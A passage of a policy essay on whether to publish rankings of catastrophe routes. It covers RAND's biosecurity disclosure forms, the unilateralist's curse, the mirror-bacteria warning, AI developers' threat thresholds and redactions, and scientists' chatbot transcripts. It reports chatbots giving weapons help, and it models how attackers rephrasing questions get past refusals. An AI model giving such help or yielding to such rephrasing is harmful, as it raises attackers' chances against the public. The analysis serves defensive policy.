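A publisher that explains its criteria also tells readers how to apply them. EPA's assessment concluded that motivated and skilled people could estimate the worst-case consequences "with relative ease" from data, guidance and models already widely available, while the general public was unlikely to. If that is right, the restrictions kept the estimates mainly from people who were no threat. However, EPA was arguing for disclosure and had an interest in making secrecy look futile. Estimating the consequences at one plant is also much less work than estimating them at thousands and ranking the results.

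With the invented routes, let *q* be the chance that a reader correctly works out that A is the most practical. If he fails, he picks at random from all five. Then:

**Expected success = 4% + 6*q* percentage points**

A reader who gets it right half the time succeeds 7 per cent of the time, the same rate as if the publisher had named A and B as its top band. Withholding the names protects against this reader no better than publishing that band would, and the band would have been more useful to defenders.

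A skilled reader might have guessed A without any help, so the publisher is only partly responsible for this. If the published method raises his chance of identifying A from 30 to 50 per cent, his expected success rises from 5.8 to 7 per cent, so publishing the method adds 1.2 percentage points. The gain is largest for someone who can apply a method but couldn't have devised it. A publisher can reduce the gain by describing the factors without giving their exact weights, but this makes the method harder to check.

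Readers can also identify withheld entries by elimination. If a publisher names all five routes it assessed, A to E, but releases only its reassuring assessments of C, D and E, readers can infer that A and B are the ones that worried it. Withholding the names of the harmless routes as well prevents this. The Index reportedly names none of its 57 tools, including the 29 that needed no immediate action.

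Detailed totals can also reveal individual entries. If a publisher sorts a few dozen entries by country and type, some cells of the table will contain only one entry, which a specialist may recognise. Frequent updates are risky too, because a total that rises by one just after a well-known development points to that development. Publishers can merge small cells and release updates in batches, but this makes the figures less informative and less timely.

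Sometimes the published part of a document repeats what is supposed to be secret. EPA once proposed removing all details of worst-case scenarios from the executive summaries of companies' plans, according to ISHN's *EPA wants to revise risk management plans*. Restricting the analyses does little good if a summary of them circulates freely. Somebody has to check what an outsider could learn from the redacted version, preferably somebody who did not write the original and doesn't already know what was withheld.

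### What a visible gap tells an attacker

An attacker may take an omission as a sign of value, as readers did with *Spycatcher*, even if nobody can work out what was omitted. An omission reveals less if the publisher often withholds things that don't matter.

Suppose an institute has 100 findings, 20 of them dangerous. It publishes all the titles but withholds the contents of every dangerous finding and some of the harmless ones. An attacker can see which findings were withheld but not why.

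| Share of harmless findings also withheld | Chance that a withheld finding is dangerous | Harmless findings lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| 10% | about 71% | 8 |
| 50% | about 33% | 40 |
| All | 20% | 80 |

If the institute withholds only dangerous findings, the gaps show readers exactly which findings are dangerous. It can remove this signal completely only by withholding everything, which would deprive other researchers of 80 harmless findings. If it instead withholds a whole class of results under a rule fixed in advance, readers can't tell from the gap whether any particular result in that class is dangerous. Judging each finding separately keeps fewer harmless findings from researchers, but each refusal then reveals more about the finding withheld.

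Labels can send the same signal. Three of Zakaria's slides are marked "not cleared for public release", although they are online. They contain totals, broad recommendations and a short account of research that others had already announced, so the label may be left over from a draft. An attacker who took the label seriously would waste his time. But officials who often see such warnings on harmless material may stop taking them seriously, even when they handle dangerous material.

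The 1999 law sent a much stronger signal because, by restricting the worst-case data, Congress publicly confirmed that the data existed and that officials thought terrorists could use them. Al-Zawahiri's message about his enemies' warnings, written the same year, suggests that such confirmation can matter. Congress could hardly have avoided it, because a democratic legislature can't easily pass a public-access law in secret. The signal was also less useful to terrorists than the data would have been, since it revealed that a ranking of plants would be valuable but not which plants were at the top.

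An institute, unlike a legislature, can withhold a finding without telling anyone. Attackers then get no hint that something is missing, but neither do defenders, who may take the published list as complete. A planner who sees only B, C, D and E could reasonably conclude that B is the most practical route and spend the whole budget there, while A, the withheld route, still works 10 per cent of the time. Saying that the list is incomplete, without saying where or by how much, would warn the planner and tell an attacker very little.

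## How reviewers decide what to release

The person who produced a finding may not be the best judge of what to withhold or whether to say that something is missing. Some laws limit what AI developers may redact. US government reviews of hazardous biology mostly cover federally funded work on listed agents, so a think tank that ranks catastrophe routes largely has to decide for itself what to release.

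*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for deciding what to release at RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats. It is a working paper and has not been peer-reviewed by a journal. The researchers tried out the procedure's questions in a tabletop exercise and on existing RAND projects, but give no results from either.

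### Two forms and a matrix

The lead researcher fills in the first form while writing the proposal. The first question is whether the project is likely to discover a new kind of information hazard, create a new instance of a known kind, or amplify an existing one. If the researcher answers "no" and the centre's leaders agree, she can skip the remaining questions. Otherwise she describes the worrying information, who could exploit it, how severe the harm might be and how to reduce it. She also lists the project's benefits, including any unrelated to the danger that would be lost if the centre dropped the project. The form should take most people less than half an hour.

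The second form has 16 questions and is due within eight weeks of the project's start, or by its midpoint if that comes sooner. By then the researchers should have a clearer idea of what they will find. They explain how new and how accessible the information is, and score the likelihood of misuse from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain). Their answers about how well anyone could prevent, detect, trace or limit the misuse help determine a consequence score from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They can answer "I don't know" to some of these questions, and the leaders then look more closely.

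The researchers average the scores and use the results to place the project on a five-by-five matrix, which puts it in one of four groups.

| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Do the research, with no restrictions |
| Intermediate | Do the research, but publish it without hazardous parts such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Do the research, but share the results only with selected readers who need them |
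| Critical | Do not do the research |

In Atanda and colleagues' example, a project scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequence. These scores put it in the intermediate group, so the centre would publish the results but redact the methods and any sensitive data.

Leaders can depart from the matrix, and in difficult cases they can convene an advisory board of internal and outside experts. When the project ends, the researchers complete both forms again before publication, in case the work has produced an unexpected hazard.

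A good reason to begin so early is that a late attempt at secrecy can advertise what it is meant to hide, as Lewis and colleagues warn. In September 2011 a Dutch virologist presented a controversial influenza experiment at a conference in Malta. A US advisory board considered the paper only later, and by the time it recommended against publication, the experiment was famous. RAND's first form would at least have raised the question before anyone did the work.

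The procedure still depends heavily on self-assessment. The researcher scores her own project, and the leaders who check her scores may also want the centre to publish. Atanda and colleagues accept that self-regulation can fall short, but they keep every decision inside the centre.

### Scoring a ranking of routes A to E

A ranking can amplify an existing hazard by drawing attention to it. Suppose the centre plans to rank the invented routes A to E by practicality, using only public sources. The lead researcher might consider the routes one at a time, see that all five are familiar and wrongly answer "no" to the first question. The form mentions amplification, but a busy researcher could easily miss that this applies to rankings.

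The second form might come too soon. Eight weeks in, the analysts may have studied A and B but not yet compared all five routes. The main hazard is their ranking, which may not exist until the project is nearly over. The researcher could describe five modest hazards accurately and leave out the one that matters most. Reviewers would then have to catch it in the final assessment, when secrecy is most likely to backfire.

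The scores are also a poor fit. Atanda and colleagues adapted their likelihood scale from a directive on how US intelligence analysts should express probabilities. They merged its two lowest ranges, which together run from 1 to 20 per cent, into a score of 1. RAND's questions are about misuse, which differs slightly from a route's chance of success. But if reviewers scored the invented chances on this scale, all five routes would get a 1, even though A is ten times as likely to work as E.

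If each route would also be catastrophic, each scores 5 for consequence. Atanda and colleagues note that unlikely but severe events can end up in the intermediate group, where the standard advice is to publish the results without the methods. This makes sense for a laboratory study, in which the method is often what an attacker needs. In a ranking, the result is the hazardous part. An attacker who would have chosen at random and who sees only the order still goes from a 4 per cent chance of success to 10 per cent. Meanwhile, a critic who can't see how the analysts scored the routes will struggle to show that they have confused A with C. **Redacting the methods of a ranking can therefore take more from defenders than from attackers.**

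Reviewing the methods is still useful because they can contain hazards of their own. The leaders could also choose another option, such as publishing a risk band, because Atanda and colleagues describe their list of actions as only a starting point. But someone first has to notice that the order of the ranking needs protecting. It would help if the form also asked what a reader could learn from the findings together but not from any one of them, so that reviewers could assess the ranking as a whole. US secrecy rules already apply a similar test to compilations of unclassified facts.

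Atanda and colleagues also acknowledge that a risk matrix is least reliable for small probabilities, because chances of 0.01 per cent and 1 per cent can share a bin. If two events would each kill a million people, a 0.01 per cent chance gives 100 expected deaths and a 1 per cent chance gives 10,000, but both would get the same rating. For rare and severe events, they therefore recommend especially careful judgement, which may include calculating the expected harm directly and comparing it with that of other unlikely but grave events. This is sensible, but the comparison would itself be a small ranking of catastrophes, and the centre would have to decide who could see it.

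### One release is enough

RAND's procedure governs only what RAND does. If other institutes have worked out the same order, any of them can publish it.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations like this, in which several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each decides by estimating whether it would do more good than harm. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. If the action is harmful, whoever takes it will have underestimated the harm, and the more people there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them will do so. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased.

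Let *p* be the chance that any one person wrongly judges a hazardous result safe to release. If *N* people hold the result and make their errors independently, then:

**Chance that somebody releases it = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ**

If 25 people hold a dangerous result and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to release, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72 per cent. The table also shows the chance of release if one or two other holders must first independently judge it safe.

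| People who hold the result | Anyone can release it alone | Two must agree | Three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 9% | 1% |
| 25 | 72% | 36% | 13% |

A second opinion therefore helps a great deal in a small group, and in a large one it still halves the risk.

Bostrom and colleagues give a historical example that resembles a ranking, because it involves putting pieces together. In the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided not to reveal it. Staff at The Progressive, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it, because they believed nuclear secrecy let a small elite set policy without public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether this did more harm than good.

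People can correct for the unilateralist's curse on their own by requiring a larger apparent benefit before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold for a simple case, measuring benefit in standard deviations of each person's error. If only one person can act, they should do so whenever the benefit looks positive. The threshold rises to 0.54 if two people can act and to 1 if four can. Using this correction requires a rough idea of how many others could act, which an analyst with a secret ranking may not have.

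### What joint decisions cost

The more obvious remedy is for the people who hold the result to decide together. Bostrom and colleagues suggest sharing evidence and arguments, following existing laws and customs, or taking a majority vote and accepting the outcome. In the example with 25 people, a majority would wrongly vote for release in about one in 30 billion cases.

That very small number depends on the errors being independent, but committee members read the same briefing and listen to the same confident colleague. If a faulty briefing misleads all of them 5 per cent of the time, the majority will be wrong 5 per cent of the time, no less often than a single person. To reduce *groupthink*, the tendency of a group to agree too readily, a committee can have its members write down their judgements before they hear anyone else's. RAND's review board would be most useful if its outside experts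 did this.

Deliberation also takes time. In mid-1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause certain genetic experiments until they could discuss the safety concerns together, and the pause held until a conference in February 1975. Bostrom and colleagues count this as a success. But if a government is defending route C by mistake, every month of discussion leaves route A open to attackers who already know the ranking.

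Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. If 25 people must all agree to release a safe and useful result, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is again about 72 per cent.

Joint decisions can also require people to share the information they are deciding whether to release. Bostrom and colleagues propose that someone who can't safely consult the others should imagine their votes, and act only if a majority would approve. People tend to overestimate how much others agree with them, so an imagined vote helps less than a real one.

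Researchers disagree about how much to worry about the curse. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often manage the problem already. For example, a chemist with a promising but possibly harmful drug should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to find the harm. He thinks the curse matters most for new technologies, poorly regulated areas and small chances of extreme harm. A ranking of catastrophe routes carries a small chance of extreme harm, and no later stage of testing can withdraw it once it is published.

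A blog post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasises that Bostrom and colleagues concede history does not clearly favour conformity. Many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that outsiders should perhaps be included in the vote. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier draft by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), adds the worry that better coordination strengthens groups that are already powerful. If a ranking showed that officials' defences were inadequate, they might all agree out of self-interest to keep it secret, and they might be wrong to do so.

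### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024 a large group of scientists decided together to publicise the danger of *mirror bacteria*, synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Nobody has made any. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), their article in *Science*, warned that the immune defences of people, animals and plants might largely fail to recognise them.

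Like a ranking, their article raised the question of whether to draw attention to a danger. The idea of mirror life was already public. James Smith, a co-author, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that people had suggested it since the 1800s and had occasionally mentioned its risks, but that nobody had examined those risks properly until 2024.

The 38 authors came from nine countries, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024), and included synthetic biologists, immunologists and ecologists. Smith says the organisers asked leading specialists to find a flaw in the analysis and none could, which helped overcome his initial scepticism. He also says everyone who had previously declared an interest in making mirror life took part in the discussion and now opposes making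 it.

This process is much stronger than one researcher's self-assessment, and the change of mind among people who had wanted to do the work is particularly good evidence. Its limits are that Smith, who helped coordinate the group, directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit set up to address the risk, and that a specialist who remained unconvinced would have had no reason to sign. The group also had to stay fairly discreet while it deliberated. If each of 38 people had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish early, the chance that at least one would do so was about 86 per cent.

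The group explained its decision in the *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria*, which runs to about 300 pages. Adamala and her co-authors conceded that releasing it "inevitably draws attention to a potentially destructive scientific development". They did not think publicity was always the best way to deal with a threat, but they thought it necessary in this case, first of all to prevent accidents and well-intentioned development. Scientists had long hoped to create mirror life and would probably succeed eventually if nobody raised serious concerns.

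That argument is persuasive because the people who most needed the warning were scattered, well-meaning and impossible to list in advance. A private briefing could not have reached a student who might take up the subject in five years. There was also time to act, since the authors thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. The same case is harder to make for a ranking of routes A to E, because no well-meaning person is working towards A without realising the danger.

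The decision shows very little of the usual abstraction or redaction. The authors named the danger and assessed how feasible and how harmful it was, but they did not give a definitive estimate of the risk. IFLScience's *What Are Mirror Bacteria And Are They A Threat To Humanity* reports that co-author Michael Kay said they did not have enough information to make one. Although they did not omit the estimate out of caution, without it a reader can't say where mirror bacteria belong in a ranking of catastrophe routes.

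Several foundations financed the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to coordinate further scientific work. One of them, Open Philanthropy, had helped pay for the original research and also funded RAND's framework. An M. L. Nicotra, probably the RAND author of that name, also signed the Science article. The two projects' agreement about when to disclose is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

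The clearest result so far is voluntary restraint. In Think Global Health's *Mirror Life*, some of the authors argued that this was not enough and governments needed to adopt lasting policy. In the 80,000 Hours interview published in January 2026, Smith estimated that about ten people were working full-time on the risks. He thought a newcomer could probably become their country's leading expert on mirror-life policy within weeks or months, which suggests few governments were giving it much attention.

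Smith now worries mainly about malicious actors, because he thinks no well-meaning scientist would go ahead. If he is right, the warning has already achieved much of its first purpose, but the attention it drew will last. He notes that several prominent writers on AI have since discussed mirror bacteria, so the idea has reached people who would not read a 300-page report on biology. The balance of benefit and harm may depend on whether governments introduce controls before the technology matures.

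One commenter on *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay about the announcement, thought that the scientists had acknowledged the many unknowns well, but that these would be hard to convey in a newspaper article or policy brief. Another pointed out that this danger should be easier to deal with than most, because there is no strong argument for building mirror life. The American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* describes how individual mirror molecules might make longer-lasting drugs, because the body's enzymes break them down more slowly. A careless ban could therefore stop useful research that does not involve making a whole mirror organism.

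On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on the *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* suggested that having one worst case everybody can discuss might improve debates about all the others, because so much of biosecurity is secret that outsiders find it hard to judge how serious the risks are. The scientists had not claimed this benefit. Another commenter replied that the field already had public examples, including earlier disputes over risky virus research.

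## What AI developers disclose about the threats they rank highest

The largest AI developers regularly have to decide what to reveal, because they have promised to publish what they think their products could help someone do. Their safety frameworks rank threats coarsely, as either tracked or untracked, and set the capability levels that trigger stronger safeguards. These thresholds add some information about how practical a threat is, since a company that announces a model has crossed one also discloses that some kind of attacker can now get further than before.

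### How specific the frameworks are

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems that sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one covers AI that automates research.

The two weapons thresholds describe the attacker in some detail. In one, people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, want to make a known kind of weapon. In the other, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities is trying to create a new kind. The company asks whether a model could replace the kind of specialist of whom there may be only a few hundred in the world. To measure how much help the model adds, it suggests comparing what the team could do with it to what they could do using only the best AI models of 2023. The policy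 warns that people with only basic training may soon be able to make weapons, but it doesn't say which weapon worries the company most or which step is hardest.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical harm, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Each category has a "High" and a "Critical" level. The "High" level for biological harm refers to a novice with basic relevant training, so it is about as specific as Anthropic's. OpenAI also listed dangers it was studying that did not yet meet its criteria for tracking, so readers can see some of the threats it ranks lower.

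The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers a wider set of harms, including harmful manipulation. Its weapons threshold refers to attackers with low to medium resources and to "reference scenarios" that the framework doesn't describe. The company's testers can work from detailed scenarios that readers of the framework don't see.

The three lists differ on cyberattacks, which Anthropic leaves out of its four thresholds. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) finds this odd, although he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough. But in June Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments make developers test for four categories of risk, including offensive cyber operations. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios'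 *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). So an attacker would be wrong to treat a danger's absence from one company's list as a sign that it is impractical. Comparing the lists would show him which harms all three companies fear, but each category covers so many routes that he would learn little about where to start.

### A threshold that moved

Anthropic publishes a *system card* with each new model, which reports test results and whether the model crosses a threshold. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that the model did not cross the threshold for novel weapons.

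Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had changed that threshold. In its list of revisions, Anthropic (2026) described the change as a way to "better track the threat model of concern". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" such attackers, while the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic would have found it much harder to argue that Mythos 5 was below the old threshold.

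The new threshold may well be better, because "significantly help" is vague. Thezvi considers replacing experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. He also expects developers to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, which would defeat the purpose of setting thresholds in advance.

Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online and lists what has changed, so outsiders could have this argument without knowing anything about particular routes. Publishing thresholds and their history seems to be one of the safer forms of openness, since critics can use it to catch a company lowering its standards and an attacker gains almost nothing from it.

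### What the Risk Reports publish and redact

Anthropic also publishes a broader assessment every three to six months. The first, its *Risk Report* (2026) for February, describes the threat, the relevant models, their capabilities and the safeguards for each of the four categories, then rates the risk. Three of the ratings were versions of "very low", and the fourth was "low", with substantial uncertainty.

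The summary table gives no probabilities for "low" and "very low", so a reader can't tell whether "low" means twice as much risk as "very low" or a hundred times as much. The UK's risk register does publish the probability cut-offs for its ratings.

The verdicts wouldn't help an attacker much even with numbers attached. They rate the risk from Anthropic's models after safeguards, which depends on how many people try to misuse the models and how much the models help them. A very practical route could get a "very low" rating because attackers don't need Claude for it. An attacker who read the verdicts as a ranking of routes A to E by practicality might choose a less practical one.

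The amount of detail varies between the chapters. The contents list for the chapter on sabotage by AI systems names eight pathways and gives each its own assessment. The two weapons chapters have no such list. This is sensible, because a person looking for a way to cause harm can't simply choose to have an AI system turn against its developer, whereas a list of weapons pathways would come much closer to the kind of ranking an attacker could use. (A future AI model trained on public text could, in principle, learn from the sabotage list.)

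One appendix appears in the contents list only as "[Appendix redacted]". Anthropic's policy lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as grounds for redaction, but doesn't rule out others. The company promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, though often in very general terms.

Honest justifications for redactions can also direct an attacker's attention. Suppose a document has ten redactions, two of them for public safety. An attacker who sees only ten blanks has a 20 per cent chance of picking a dangerous one. If each blank is labelled with its reason, he can go straight to those two. A developer could avoid this by publishing only the number of redactions made for each reason, which an outside reviewer could confirm.

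The most sensitive comparison may not be in the reports. In its policy, Anthropic promises to identify "the most concerning specific threat pathways" for novel weapons, recommend ways to detect and respond to them, and share all this with policymakers. That would be a ranking the public knows about but cannot read. This favours defence if the policymakers can fund defences, but the commitment doesn't specify who they are or which countries they serve.

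### Disclosing a failure after fixing it

The second Risk Report, a 186-page document published on 14 August, discloses that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, The Next Web reports.

Anthropic used another of its models to search these exchanges, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on the model having flagged the right transcripts.

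This disclosure resembles announcing a software flaw after releasing the patch. Attackers can't use a gap that has already closed, and Anthropic says it hoped other developers would check for the same one. The company also corrected its February rating of the risk from weapons, from "very low" to "low". It had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, so readers of the February report could not have found the error. Publication therefore doesn't seem to have led to the correction, though it let readers see it.

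Test scores are also becoming less useful. Axios reports that Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased model, because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. When every new model gets close to full marks, a published score doesn't show how much more an attacker could do with the latest model.

### Who sees the full version

Anthropic shares its final, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. If each of 200 readers had a 1 per cent chance of leaking a report each year, the invented figure used earlier, the chance of at least one leak within a year would be about 87 per cent. Employees may be much more careful, but a document with so many readers is a poor place for a ranking of the most practical routes.

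Outside reviewers can see everything except what Anthropic must remove to comply with the law or preserve its legal rights. They may publish their disagreements, and Anthropic asks them to judge whether its redactions were reasonable. Anthropic must commission such a review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review, but it had not done so for the August report.

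METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has reviewed some of Anthropic's work with more access than the public has. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) draws partly on an earlier review. For that earlier review, METR's staff read five passages missing from the public version of a report on sabotage, saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where its conclusions depend on evidence that the public can't see.

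Both METR reviews concern sabotage and automated research. They are a good model for checking redactions, but they don't show whether Anthropic's redactions about weapons are reasonable, and those matter most for a ranking of routes.

Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review its August draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. In its review, the model criticized the company for fully redacting an incident that was among the most informative about whether its models behave as intended. It wrote that Anthropic could have included an abstracted version and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair, but still left the incident out. It is unusual for a developer to publish an objection to one of its own redactions, although a company's own product is hardly an independent reviewer, as the review acknowledged.

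Elected officials don't necessarily get more information than the public. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had failed to fully answer questions about security incidents during its tests, including whether the three it had disclosed were the only ones. A letter from a member of Congress doesn't alone oblige the company to provide such details.

### What the law lets developers withhold

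Developers' frameworks were a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). The three sets of rules therefore require similar documents. They differ more in who can see the parts a company removes.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework each year describing how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. They may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law's text also allows redactions for public safety, the ground that covers information hazards. A developer must describe the nature of its redactions and the reasons for them, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

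SB 53 doesn't require developers to routinely give that information to the state. According to CalMatters, large developers instead send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in danger. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that these incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, although officials may share them with the governor, the legislature and the federal government. California officials may therefore know more than the public about an incident without ever seeing a redacted passage about a threat.

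The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) goes further. Companies that sign it give their unredacted frameworks to the AI Office, which oversees the most capable models under the EU's AI Act. They also give the office a report on each such model, which they may redact only where national security law requires it. They publish only summaries, and only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove anything that would undermine their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

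Of these arrangements, the European one comes closest to pairing a full private ranking with a vague public version. Its weakness is that the AI Office supervises companies but doesn't buy vaccines or protect buildings. If a model report shows that a route has become much more practical, someone still has to tell the health or interior ministry that could defend against it.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, would have made developers publish a redacted safety protocol. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could have asked for a version with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

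### The transcripts that scientists gave to the New York Times

These rules cover what companies write about their models, but much of the same information might come from the models themselves. In April 2026 the New York Times published an investigation by Gabriel Dance into what chatbots reveal about biological weapons. According to La Nación's Spanish translation, *Bots de IA le explicaron a científicos cómo fabricar armas biológicas*, experts who test products for AI companies had given the Times more than a dozen conversations. Some of the chatbots were available to anyone.

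David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, tested one chatbot before its release. He asked the newspaper not to print certain details of the conversation, for fear of inspiring an attack. He also wouldn't name the chatbot, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with the company. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he considered them insufficient. Omitting the details probably protects the public, but anonymity mainly benefits the company, since nobody outside can press it to do better or test whether the added safeguards work.

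Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* reports that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought some of his own chatbot conversations were too dangerous to share. The newspaper briefly described several others and named the chatbots involved. At least one conversation included a ranking ordered by harm. Outlets in several countries carried the story, including Malaysia's The Star (*AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, 2026), so it drew a great deal of attention to the subject while giving few specifics.

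According to Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, the companies replied that their safeguards were improving and that their tools did not provide enough information to cause real-world harm. Dozens of experts told the Times that AI was one of several recent advances that had significantly raised the risk, because more people could now cause harm, though most experts still thought a major biological catastrophe unlikely.

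The transcripts are strong evidence that chatbots sometimes answer such questions, but much weaker evidence of how often, because the scientists chose which conversations to share and we can't tell from those how many requests the chatbots refused. The testers were also experts, who know what to ask and can recognise a good answer. An amateur might get less from the same chatbot and be unable to tell good answers from bad ones.

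Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, privately briefed the White House on the problem in the spring of 2023, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity* (2026). His briefing warned the government without publicising the danger. The later transcripts suggest that, three years on, developers still had not stopped their chatbots from answering.

### What withholding achieves when a chatbot can compare routes

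In the earlier formula, a ranking's counterfactual help depends on what an attacker would have chosen without it. A chatbot can improve that choice, so the ranking adds less. How much less depends on whether the chatbot answers and whether its answer is right.

Suppose an attacker asks a chatbot which of the invented routes A to E is most practical. Let *a* be the chance that he gets an answer and *c* the chance that the answer is A. A wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the other four, which work 2.5 per cent of the time on average. If the chatbot refuses, he chooses at random and succeeds 4 per cent of the time.

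**Expected success = *a* × (2.5% + 7.5% × *c*) + (1 − *a*) × 4%**

| Chance of an answer | Chance that the answer is right | Success with the chatbot alone | What a published ranking would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 4% | 6 points |
| 40% | 50% | 4.9% | 5.1 points |
| 100% | 10% | 3.25% | 6.75 points |
| 100% | 50% | 6.25% | 3.75 points |
| 100% | 90% | 9.25% | 0.75 points |

An attacker who relies on a chatbot that always answers but is right less than 20 per cent of the time does worse than one who chooses at random. If the chatbot is nearly always right, keeping the ranking secret gives almost no protection against anyone who can use the chatbot.

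Refusals matter less than the second row suggests, because an attacker can ask again. If he tries five versions of his question and each has an independent 40 per cent chance of getting an answer, he has a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one. If he follows the first answer he gets, he would succeed about 6.1 per cent of the time, almost as often as with a chatbot that never refuses. Refusals protect much better if a chatbot that rejects one version of a question also rejects the others.

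But each attempt gives the developer another chance to notice the attacker. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes malicious uses of Claude the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some of them biological, and says it shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate. Someone who downloads a think tank's ranking is much harder to pick out from its other readers. An attacker can avoid this monitoring by running an openly available model on his own computer, if he can find one good enough.

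An expert ranking also carries more authority than a chatbot's answer. A chatbot may sound equally sure whether it is right or wrong, and an attacker who can't judge the answer doesn't know *c*. This matters most for an attacker already set on route E. Suppose there is only a one in four chance that he follows a chatbot's advice over his own plan, and the chatbot always answers but is right half the time. He then succeeds about 2.3 per cent of the time. If he would certainly believe a ranking from a national academy, publishing one adds about 7.7 percentage points to his chance of success, far more than the table suggests.

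Publication can improve the chatbot as well. Developers train their models on public text, and many chatbots can search the web, so a published ranking may become part of the answer. If that raises *c* from 50 to 90 per cent, everyone who gets an answer gains 3 percentage points, including people who have never heard of the institute that published it. **A ranking that stays private also stays out of the chatbots' answers.**

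This protection will shrink if models learn to work out the order from scattered facts. In its August report, Anthropic already concedes that its models may significantly help relevant attackers. That doesn't mean the models can rank routes accurately, and the transcripts don't show whether they can, because producing a ranking is much easier than producing a correct one. A developer could test this privately by comparing its model's answers with a secret expert ranking. The result would help institutes judge how much their own secrecy still achieves, but publishing the score would also show attackers how far to trust the model.

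If the models become that good, protecting the ranking will depend mostly on who can use them. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, wants only trusted researchers to have access to AI tools capable of advanced biological work, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026). His proposal would have to cover every developer with a sufficiently capable model, because one unrestricted model would be enough for an attacker.

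## What researchers and policymakers lose when details are withheld

As chatbots make secrecy less protective, the losses it causes matter more. Most documented examples of these losses come from biosecurity, and many come from *effective altruism*, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and have put a lot of money into preventing catastrophes.

### Estimates that outsiders can't check

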